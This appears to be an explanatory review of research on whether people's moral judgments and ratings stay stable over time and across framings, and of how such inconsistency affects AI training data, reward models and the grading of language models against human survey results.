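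Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not what is morally right, and suggests that questions about preferences and decisions are more sensitive to framing. The exclusion is reasonable in a debate about moral knowledge, but it should give little reassurance to people who build AI systems, because their surveys usually ask for a decision, such as which patient should get a kidney or which group a car should spare.

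Showing the same person both versions is a more direct way to find out who changes their mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, arguing that comparisons between groups cannot show how widespread the effects are. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald and colleagues found an average of d = 0.67 in experiments of this kind, but they warn that it isn't comparable with the 0.50, because d is calculated differently in the two designs.

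*Fallible but improvable* (2026) found that the same person often rates morally equivalent cases differently, though the differences can be small. In the main experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time, counting any difference at all, and the average gap was about one point.

Participants then judged all the cases again. When the cases appeared one at a time, as before, people's inconsistency scores fell by an average of 23%. When the two cases in each pair appeared together on one screen, the scores fell by 38%. When people also saw their earlier answers and were asked whether those were consistent, the scores fell by 48%, but the extra improvement could have been due to chance. Of the pairs that had been inconsistent in the first round, 46% were fully consistent in the second and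 30% had not changed at all. Some people noticed and admitted the inconsistency but did not change their answers. Putting equivalent questions side by side is an easy way to improve a survey, but it removes only some of the inconsistency. Trials of deliberation can test whether discussion with other people does more.

Framing effects have also held up better than some other findings in psychology. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts them with priming, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to change people's judgments, which has repeatedly failed to replicate, while research on framing "continues to look very solid". Still, *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested 1,040 participants on the classic trolley dilemma and found no significant effect of framing on their choices. Because results vary widely from one scenario to the next, an occasional null result is to be expected.

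### Judgments that barely move

Some moral judgments barely change under nearly everything experimenters have tried. The clearest case is the judgment about pushing a man to his death to save five others. In an experiment by Lanteri and two colleagues that Demaree-Cotton includes, 46% of participants found the push acceptable when they had seen Switch first and 48% when they had not, while approval of Switch itself moved between 94% and 78%. Participants disagreed about the push, but the order of the questions had almost no effect on how many accepted it. Judgments about moral luck were also fairly steady in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, where changing the order of the lucky and unlucky cases moved the share who rated them the same by only 4 to 8 points.

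Of the preferences measured in the Moral Machine, the preference for saving more lives was the most consistent across experiments. It appeared in the dilemmas, in both conditions of Bigman and Gray's first study and on the sliders. The preference for saving humans over animals was strong in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not test it. The weights on gender, fitness and status fell sharply when people could ask for equal treatment.

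Research outside ethics suggests what the steady cases may have in common. In a review that Demaree-Cotton cites, framing effects shrank or disappeared when people had strong attitudes, as they often do about abortion, when they were personally involved, or when the thing they were judging was extreme rather than moderate. Demaree-Cotton infers that trolley experiments exaggerate how unstable moral judgment is, since everyday moral questions are usually clearer and people care more about the answers. That is plausible, although the evidence comes mostly from non-moral judgments. But developers commission surveys for questions on which people have no strong or settled view, such as how many years of life should count for as much as one dependent child, and wording and order are likely to influence those answers most.

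## Asking the same people the same question again

People expect moral judgments to be steadier than tastes, as *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) shows with an example. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without owing anybody an explanation, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next does owe one, unless they have learned something in between. Most surveys for AI systems rely on the same expectation, which researchers can test by asking the same people the same question on different days.

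### Trolley problems a week apart

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) reported an early test in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* In two sessions at least eight days apart, 122 adults judged whether a sacrifice was morally appropriate in each of five trolley-style dilemmas. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means the first average didn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicted it perfectly. Helzer and colleagues regard 0.66 as highly consistent.

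Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people, nearly all of them British, judge six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save a group. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for "neither". In the second round the characters had new names, which made the dilemmas a little harder to recognise. The average correlation between the two rounds was again 0.66.

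The match is partly a coincidence. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers before comparing the sessions, which cancels out some of the accidental changes in single answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the sessions one dilemma at a time and then averaged the six correlations, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. The first method suits a developer who wants to know how strongly a person generally favours saving more lives. Single answers are more useful for a verdict on a particular case, and changes in them are easier to see as percentages.

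| Dilemma | The act in question | Changed their rating | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Diverting poisonous gas from five workers to one | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Making noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers to one | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smothering one's own crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 51% | 12% |
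| Footbridge | Pushing a man in front of a runaway railway car | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Killing a patient to give the organs to five others | 30% | 8% |

On average, 14% of participants switched sides on a given dilemma, meaning they crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The smallest possible switch is two points, from 3 to 5, but the average was 3.6, more than half the length of the scale. So these participants were not just wavering around neutral.

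Ratings of Gas were the least stable. Gas is the Switch problem with gas in place of a trolley, and question order affected ratings of Switch more than those of any other case. Ratings of Footbridge and Transplant, which most people find much worse, changed less. Expedition fits this pattern less well, perhaps because the hostage will die whatever happens.

Many participants switched sides, not just a few who clicked at random. While 46% never switched, a third did so on one dilemma, and most of the rest on two. If people had simply become surer of their views, most changes in ratings that stayed on the same side should have been toward the extremes, but only 45% were.

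The available comparisons suggest that people's answers to trolley problems are about as stable as their other moral judgments, even though the problems were designed to be hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations between 0.44 and 0.82 for other tests of moral judgment, including questionnaires about general principles such as fairness and loyalty. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas directly with two such questionnaires and found similar results on three measures of stability.

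### Did people have reasons for changing?

If people changed their answers because they had thought about the question for a week, that would not be a concern, and many philosophers would welcome it. To check whether reasoning explained the changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought people back for a third round, again after 6 to 8 days, and analysed the answers of 241 of them. They looked for signs of reasoning in three ways.

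Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first checked whether the changes lasted, as changes made for a reason usually should, and concluded that they generally did not. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again before the third.

That conclusion may be too strong. Overall, 12% of answers switched sides between the second and third rounds, so an odds ratio of five means, very roughly, that a third of the earlier switchers switched back, while 9% of everyone else switched. If each person had a fixed leaning and answered at random around it, half of the earlier switchers should have switched back. If every switch had been a lasting change of mind, the earlier switchers should have been no more likely to switch than other people. The result is between the two, so a fair number of the changes probably lasted, at least for a week.

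The second check was whether reflective people changed their answers more. Scores on tests of open-minded thinking, enjoyment of mental effort and resistance to tempting wrong answers did not predict who would change a rating. Two of the scores did predict who would switch sides, but very weakly and in opposite directions.

When asked, nearly half of the participants (47%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. This group accounted for between 16% and 19% of the changes in ratings. These percentages are approximate, because people often misjudge why they decided something, and some of those who reported a change of mind had not changed any rating. Still, participants would have to have forgotten a great deal of reasoning for it to explain the other four-fifths of the changes.

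### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In trolley problems, people decide whether to act at all, whereas in the surveys behind AI systems they usually choose which of two people or outcomes to favour. Boerstler and colleagues tested the second kind of choice by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. Participants were unlikely to recognise them, because the researchers kept changing the order of the patients' features and which patient was on the left.

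The researchers scored each person on each repeated pair by response stability:

response stability = times the person chose their more frequent answer / times the pair appeared

Someone who picks the same patient eight of the ten times a question is asked has a stability score of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because one of the two answers must be chosen at least half the time.

On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6%. On the four pairs that divided people, it was between 86% and 90%, so participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract says 10% to 18%, but the results for the individual pairs do not go that high.) These percentages make people look steadier than they would in a survey with only two sessions. Someone who is 86% stable will give different answers to two randomly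 chosen presentations of the same pair about 24% of the time.

The samples were small. Of the 30 people recruited for one study and the 82 for another, only 19 and 52 answered enough questions to count. The constant reshuffling also changed the layout from day to day, so some of the instability could be a reaction to that.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. In the larger study, a window told participants which patient they were about to give the kidney to and let them go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in that study, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, a median of 8 seconds versus 6. The amount of information was not the main problem either. One of the uncontroversial pairs differed in all five features, like the controversial ones, and people were 99% stable on it.

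Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when the decision was closer. They estimated each person's weights, used them to score the two patients, and calculated the gap between the scores. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern because, when one patient's score is only slightly higher, the probability of choosing that patient is near one half.

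Developers learn a person's trade-offs from close cases, where answers are least reliable. They learn little from asking whether to give a transplant to a healthy young parent or to someone who would gain nothing from it. An indifferent person might also pick A one day and B the next without any change in outlook, because the survey has no option to choose at random. Even then, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the result matters to the patients.

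The researchers also used the other 54 or so comparisons in each session. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers and used it to predict the choice in every possible comparison. On average, two models fitted to the same person's answers made the same prediction about 80% of the time.

Models of the same person will inevitably disagree sometimes when each has only 60 answers to learn from. To find out how often, Boerstler and colleagues invented a participant who followed a fixed rule, for example always favouring the longer wait and looking at other features only to break a tie. Models of different sessions with this participant agreed about 88% of the time. Limited data therefore accounted for more than half of the disagreement between models of real people, and those people's inconsistency added eight or nine percentage points.

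Models of different people agreed about 74% of the time, so participants seemed to agree with themselves only about six points more than with each other. This slightly understates how much they agreed with themselves, because models with less data disagree more, and each model in the same-person comparison used answers from only one session, while the models of different people used answers from all of each person's sessions.

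### A larger study and a second kind of stability

Keswani and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, repeated the design with many more people. Their patients differed in up to eight features, from child dependents and years on the waiting list to past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In one repeated pair, Patient A was obese and had no children, while Patient B was of normal weight and had three. But B had one alcoholic drink a day and two convictions for violent crime, and A had neither. The patients were otherwise the same.

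Average instability on the repeated pairs ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lowest where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher where the advantages were evenly divided. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would average only 34% on this measure, so 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

A person can be inconsistent on a few hard pairs and still apply the same general policy. To measure whether the policy itself changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session, had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons, and calculated

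model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree if each picked patients at random but chose A as often as it does overall. If the models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

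Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. With so many pairs of sessions, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, and this one leaves nearly all the variation between people unexplained. The study ran for up to two weeks, but on average three sessions spanned 92 hours and all five spanned 201 hours, a little more than eight days. These results therefore can't predict how far a person's weights will move in a year.

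Dropout was heavy. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results describe the 404 who completed at least three. If the people who left were less interested in the task, instability in the original sample may have been higher, but the study cannot show this.

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 at the median on each kind of stability, which produced four groups.

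| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing how much each one counted |

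A median split labels about half of the participants unstable however stable their answers are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The more informative result is that people with one dominant consideration tended to be consistent, while people who tried to balance many were not.

The team then trained three kinds of AI model to predict the choices. Two were small neural networks trained separately for each participant, and the third was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers. The Bradley–Terry version of the small networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable in both ways than for those who were stable in both. The gap for GPT-2 was 5 points, but only because its predictions were worse for everyone.

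Part of that gap is not evidence of change over time. If a person answers the same question differently on different occasions, no model can predict every answer, however much data it has. The unstable group also used more features, which makes a policy harder to learn from a limited number of choices. A better test of change is to train a model on one session and see whether its predictions get worse in later ones. For the group that was unstable in both ways, the errors of models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions rose significantly with the number of questions since training. The increase for models trained on the second session was just short of significant. The increases were smaller for other participants.

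### When a weight moves

The kidney example from the first section shows why the two kinds of stability have different consequences. Patient A had two dependents and ten years of life to gain, while Patient B had no dependents and fifteen years to gain. A scored 2.0 and B scored 1.5, and the probability of choosing A was 0.62.

Suppose a week later the same respondent's weight per dependent has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 and the weight per year is still 0.1. A's score falls to 2 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.4, while B's remains 1.5. The probability of choosing A is now 1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 0.475, and a system that gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score will give it to B.

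Random errors alone would not reverse the decision, because they shrink all the weights and leave A with the higher score. It reverses only because dependents lost importance relative to life-years. For a system that always follows the higher score, the third group in the table is therefore less of a problem than its erratic answers suggest, if the developer collects enough answers to identify the policy behind the errors. The fourth group is harder to serve, because a system using a model of last week's policy may give the kidney to the wrong patient this week.

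Yet an analyst who watched only this pair would need about 180 answers before the change and 180 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the reversal, a fall from 62% to 47.5%, at the usual significance level. Nobody will judge the same two patients 360 times with an open mind, so researchers have to infer the weights from many different comparisons. Some of the apparent movement then comes from fitting a model to limited data, as it did for the invented participant in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

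### Tired, undecided or still learning

The first two groups gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have become mentally tired and started to consider only what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are the better guide.

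The sessions were about 45 hours apart, long enough for ordinary tiredness to wear off, so boredom with the task is a more plausible explanation than exhaustion. There is also weak evidence that people did not fully endorse their shortcuts. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted weights among people with stable answers, who claimed to care about more features than they used. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, it is a reason not to treat the most consistent respondents as the most thoughtful, since a person who looks at one number and ignores the other seven will also be very consistent.

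Interviews show more closely how people reach such decisions. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked twenty Americans which features should matter in kidney allocation and then had them decide three cases aloud. Two of the cases came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers. The interviewees were also divided on these two, with 14 of the 20 choosing Patient A in one and 12 in the other.

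Four people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their view. Two did so about dependents. A third first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. This looks like learning within a single conversation. In a survey, the same person's weight on working hours would have changed between questions, and the analyst would not have known why.

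Six of the twenty were unsure of their decisions. One chose a patient because ten more years might allow a child to grow up, then added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Some said more information about the patients might change their answer. For instance, a few cared whether the dependents were still young, which was not in the descriptions. A respondent who imagines toddlers the first time and teenagers the second may choose differently while applying the same values.

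When people are undecided, their inconsistency may itself be informative. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. This argument works if the person's answers vary because legitimate considerations pull in different directions. But someone who has no view and picks whatever the page layout makes prominent could also choose A 75% of the time, and the argument does not work for them.

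Repeated questioning may also help create the preferences it measures. According to a review of the research in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), making a choice can change what people prefer, most often when the preference was initially weak or uncertain. This could partly explain why the average correlation in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study rose from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the second and third. Perhaps people settled into a view or remembered their earlier answers. The less consistent participants may also have been more likely to drop out.

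The interviews suggest that the models used to estimate the weights may also cause instability. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or similar rules. One, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two. A model that adds the same amount for every dependent cannot represent this rule. It will estimate a higher weight per dependent if many of the session's comparisons are between none and one than if most are between one and three. The weight then appears to change from session to session even though the person's rule stays the same.

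*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with models that first learn a rule for processing each feature, then combine the results with a formula such as Bradley–Terry. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's decisions at least as well as earlier models did. Better models can remove the false changes, but they do not explain why a real change occurred.

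Collecting more choices would not settle that, because a bored respondent and one who has concluded that children matter most may both always choose the patient with more children by the end of the fifth session. Asking people for their reasons, as in the interviews, might help, but twenty conversations about three cases each could not reveal much about boredom, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong. A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give some participants much shorter sessions to see whether they still come to rely on one feature, and tell others how old the children are to see whether their answers become more stable.

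## What unstable answers do to training data and trained models

Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings rarely find out whether the raters would give the same answers again, because few datasets include repeat ratings of an item by the same person. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for such repeats, including cases where the items were only nearly identical.

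The first dataset, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

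The other is *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests because those are the ones people disagree about.

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of the 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

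Both rates include differences that people may have had good reason for. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 70, people rated replies that differed at least slightly.

The problem is bigger in PluriHarms. All 673 comparisons come from just seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Someone who rates the second request 20 points higher is doing what the researchers expected, yet the paper includes that answer in the 35.7% of comparisons it counts as inconsistent. By the paper's breakdown, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases were of this kind.

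The remaining three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that each pair was the same request in different words. A person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| What both requests ask about | Average harm rating, wording A | Average harm rating, wording B | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
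| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score for the app by over 30 points, but the average hardly moved because the changes cancelled out. One person gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average reactor score was 15 points lower with one wording than with the other, so a larger sample would not remove the difference.

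A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The reactor request with the lower average mentions maximising power output, so some raters may have taken it for an engineering question. Three pairs are also far too few to show how common such effects are in training data. A follow-up survey with new wordings had only 15 participants, two of whom (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to equivalent requests.

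### Four kinds of unstable answer

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. The scores were 15 to 90 points apart. They sorted these cases into four types, each of which calls for a different response from the developer.

| Type | What happened | Example | Cases | Suggested response |
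|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no opinion but had to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view from whatever stood out at the time | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the survey or screen the raters |
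| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared about the issue but was still undecided | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on the answer |

The term non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next, and concluded that these people had no opinion to report.

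The 44 cases provide little evidence about moral judgment. Only four involved values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 involved greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and seven involved factual questions. The researchers treat this close match between subject and type as evidence that their categories are sound. But one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so small talk was almost bound to be classified as a non-attitude. The 44 cases also cannot be used to estimate how often people rate an identical reply differently, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

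In some of the cases, the person may have rated two identical replies on one screen, rather than changing their rating over time. Kirk and colleagues explain that after the first exchange of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model together. A model can easily produce the same words twice when it answers a short message, and several of the published examples, such as a reply to a thank-you, seem to come from later in a conversation. Four of the nine PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, participants may never have rated some of those replies.

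### Dropping the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at what would happen to the harm ratings if a developer dropped the less consistent raters. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they needed another measure of consistency. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They took a low ratio as a sign of consistency, because it meant that the person rated requests on the same theme alike.

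The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent half would raise the overall average by 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the averages of the two halves. The paper incorrectly describes the full 13.2-point gap as the shift that filtering would cause.

The ratio probably doesn't measure the kind of consistency that matters here. Requests on one theme can range from fairly innocent to dangerous, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have widely spread scores and could look erratic for that reason alone. A strict rater who scores nearly everything on a serious theme between 90 and 100 will have hardly any spread, and so could look consistent.

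The paper's main result is that filtering raters by consistency reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing panels of five raters and recording whether most of the panel gave a score above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everybody on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure probably adds the two, which total 28 requests (18.7%). If so, dropping the less consistent raters changed about one verdict in nine.

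Even that number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most of the requests were chosen to be borderline, and almost any change of panel will reverse some verdicts on such requests. Drawing panels from a randomly chosen half of the raters would show how many reversals to expect. The researchers also did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering would improve one.

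Other results from the same dataset suggest that the ratings contain much information about the people who gave them. Li and colleagues showed 100 of a person's ratings to the language model GPT-4.1 and had it predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it saw the whole group's average ratings instead. Part of the improvement may come from learning whether the person tends to use high or low numbers. Still, the 100 ratings would have helped little if people had answered mostly at random.

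### Would a better noise model be enough?

Statisticians have dealt with unreliable raters for decades. A Bradley–Terry model can include a separate error rate for each rater, or allow some questions to be noisier than others. A developer could then keep all the data and use the model to give less weight to the unreliable parts. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest version of the view they oppose. They accept that such models could fit the patterns they found, but argue for two reasons that more is needed.

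One reason is that inconsistent raters lean towards permissive judgments, whereas standard noise models assume that errors go equally in both directions. This argument depends on the doubtful measure of spread within themes. The other reason, that the four types of answer need different remedies, is more convincing. A rater with no opinion about a greeting and a rater alarmed by technical vocabulary may have the same error rate. The developer should ignore the answer about the greeting, but the answer about the technical request contains information, and the developer should reword that request.

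However, neither a noise model nor a taxonomy can distinguish these cases when each person answers each question once. Developers would have to collect answers to repeated and reworded questions, which a noise model could also use. The two sides therefore disagree more about what data to collect than about statistics. The cheapest version that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

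### What random errors do to an average

Simple arithmetic shows when unstable answers are harmless and when they aren't. Suppose that a share p of respondents favours option A, and that each answer has the same probability f of being the opposite of what the person really thinks. The survey records A for supporters who answer correctly, a share of p(1 − f), and for opponents who slip, a share of (1 − p)f. Adding the two gives

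observed share = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p(1 − 2f) + f

If 70% of people favour A and the error rate f is 0.15, the survey records 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.64, or 64%. This rate is realistic for hard questions, since people's answers to the repeated kidney questions varied by about that much. The majority stays the same as long as f is below 0.5, but in this example the researcher needs roughly twice as many answers to be as sure of it as without errors.

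The effect on an AMCE is even simpler. It is one average minus another, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) sets out formally, so the "+ f" in both averages disappears:

observed AMCE = true AMCE × (1 − 2f)

An error rate (f) of 0.15 shrinks every AMCE to 70% of its true size. If visitors to the Moral Machine made errors at that rate, the observed AMCE of 0.49 for age would correspond to a true value of 0.70.

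Researchers can estimate f, the probability that an answer is an error, by asking the same question twice. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability d = 2f(1 − f). So 1 − 2f equals √(1 − 2d), and dividing an observed AMCE by √(1 − 2d) undoes the shrinkage. If 25.5% of people give different answers the second time, the divisor is 0.7.

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction of this sort that political scientists have developed for conjoint experiments, which are surveys that vary several features at once, as the Moral Machine does. Clayton and colleagues reran eight prominent studies and got close to the published results each time, but found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random. A result can therefore replicate well and still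 be too small, because the same errors shrink it again in the new sample. According to the guide to their software, projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, uncorrected results can make people look indifferent when they are not, and a single repeated task is enough to correct the results.

### When errors change the ranking

Shrinkage would matter little to a system that uses only the order of the weights, unless some weights shrank more than others. This could happen if people find some features harder to judge. Suppose the true AMCE is 0.40 for having child dependents and 0.45 for gaining more years of life. People can easily picture children, so f is 0.05 on those questions, but they struggle to compare ten years with fifteen, so f is 0.15. The survey then records 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 for dependents and 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315 for years of life. The system would rank dependents first, although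 respondents care more about years of life.

The same thing can happen between groups of people. Suppose half the population favours younger patients with an AMCE of 0.30 and an error rate of 0.05, and the other half favours older patients with an AMCE of 0.40 and an error rate of 0.20. The true average favours older patients by 0.05. The survey records 0.27 in favour of younger patients for the first half and 0.24 in favour of older patients for the second, so the measured average favours younger patients by 0.015.

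An ordinary average therefore gives consistent people more influence than inconsistent ones, though nobody chose that weighting. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, the less consistent people were those who tried to balance many features. If this is generally true, surveys underweight the views of people who weigh more considerations.

Errors that go mostly one way can reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of people favour A, but the question's layout makes 15% of them pick B and affects no one else. A's share falls to 0.55 × 0.85, or 46.75%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 3 points, so B's lead is barely distinguishable from a tie. With a million, the margin is 0.1 points, and B looks like the certain winner even though most people favour A. Researchers have to change the layout to detect the error, because asking the question again in the same layout can mislead the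 same people in the same way.

Random errors also distort the scores in a reward model, unless the developer allows for them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% preference for one answer over another corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. If the error rate f is 0.15, the observed preference falls to 64% and the gap to 0.58, about a third smaller. A 95% preference falls to 81.5%, and its gap halves, from 2.94 to 1.48. Strong preferences therefore shrink proportionally more than weak ones, even at the same error rate. A reward model trained on such data would understate how much worse raters consider a dangerous answer than a clumsy one.

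### Grading language models against human answers

Researchers also use survey weights to grade language models. For Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, 75 versions of language models answered between 5,000 and 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. This produced nine AMCEs per model, one for each factor, which Takemoto compared with the nine human AMCEs:

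distance = √(sum of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)² over the nine factors)

Larger models tended to be closer to the human results. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, and models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially among smaller models. Takemoto interprets this as an improvement in moral judgment and suggests that designers could use the trend to weigh computing costs against ethical reliability.

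That interpretation depends on the human numbers being the right target. A model that matches the human results on eight factors but treats old and young people alike has a distance of 0.49, the size of the human preference on age. A second model that matches the same eight factors but always saves the young has an AMCE of 1 for age and a distance of 0.51. The two distances are nearly equal, yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment on age when the survey offered it. The first model would be much closer to their answers than the second.

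Noise in the human answers also affects the grades. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems, language models tend to have exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences in these dilemmas, while human responses show more gradation. Some of this difference may come from human error. If the human AMCE for age would be 0.70 without errors, a model with exactly that value would still appear 0.21 too extreme. The human figures are also averages over people who disagree, and there is no obvious reason for a single decision-maker to be as divided as they are.

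The model's answers are unstable too. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, used the same distance measure but began some prompts by assigning the model a character. With no character, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a distance of 0.852. Its distance from older visitors to the site was 0.707 when it was assigned the character of an older person, and its distance from progressive visitors was 1.160 when it was assigned the character of a progressive. The human groups differed little, so most of the change came from the model. One sentence in the prompt reduced the distance by 17% or increased it by 36%, which is comparable to the effect of making a model ten times larger.

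Much smaller changes in format also alter models' answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five then-leading models, all now several generations old. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. A model whose values appear closest to one country's might therefore have appeared closest to another's if the options had been listed in reverse order.

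In another experiment, the models assessed pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For three of the six pairs of values, the models' preferences differed significantly depending on whether they compared the two letters directly or rated them separately. Landy and colleagues found the same kind of effect in people's moral ratings.

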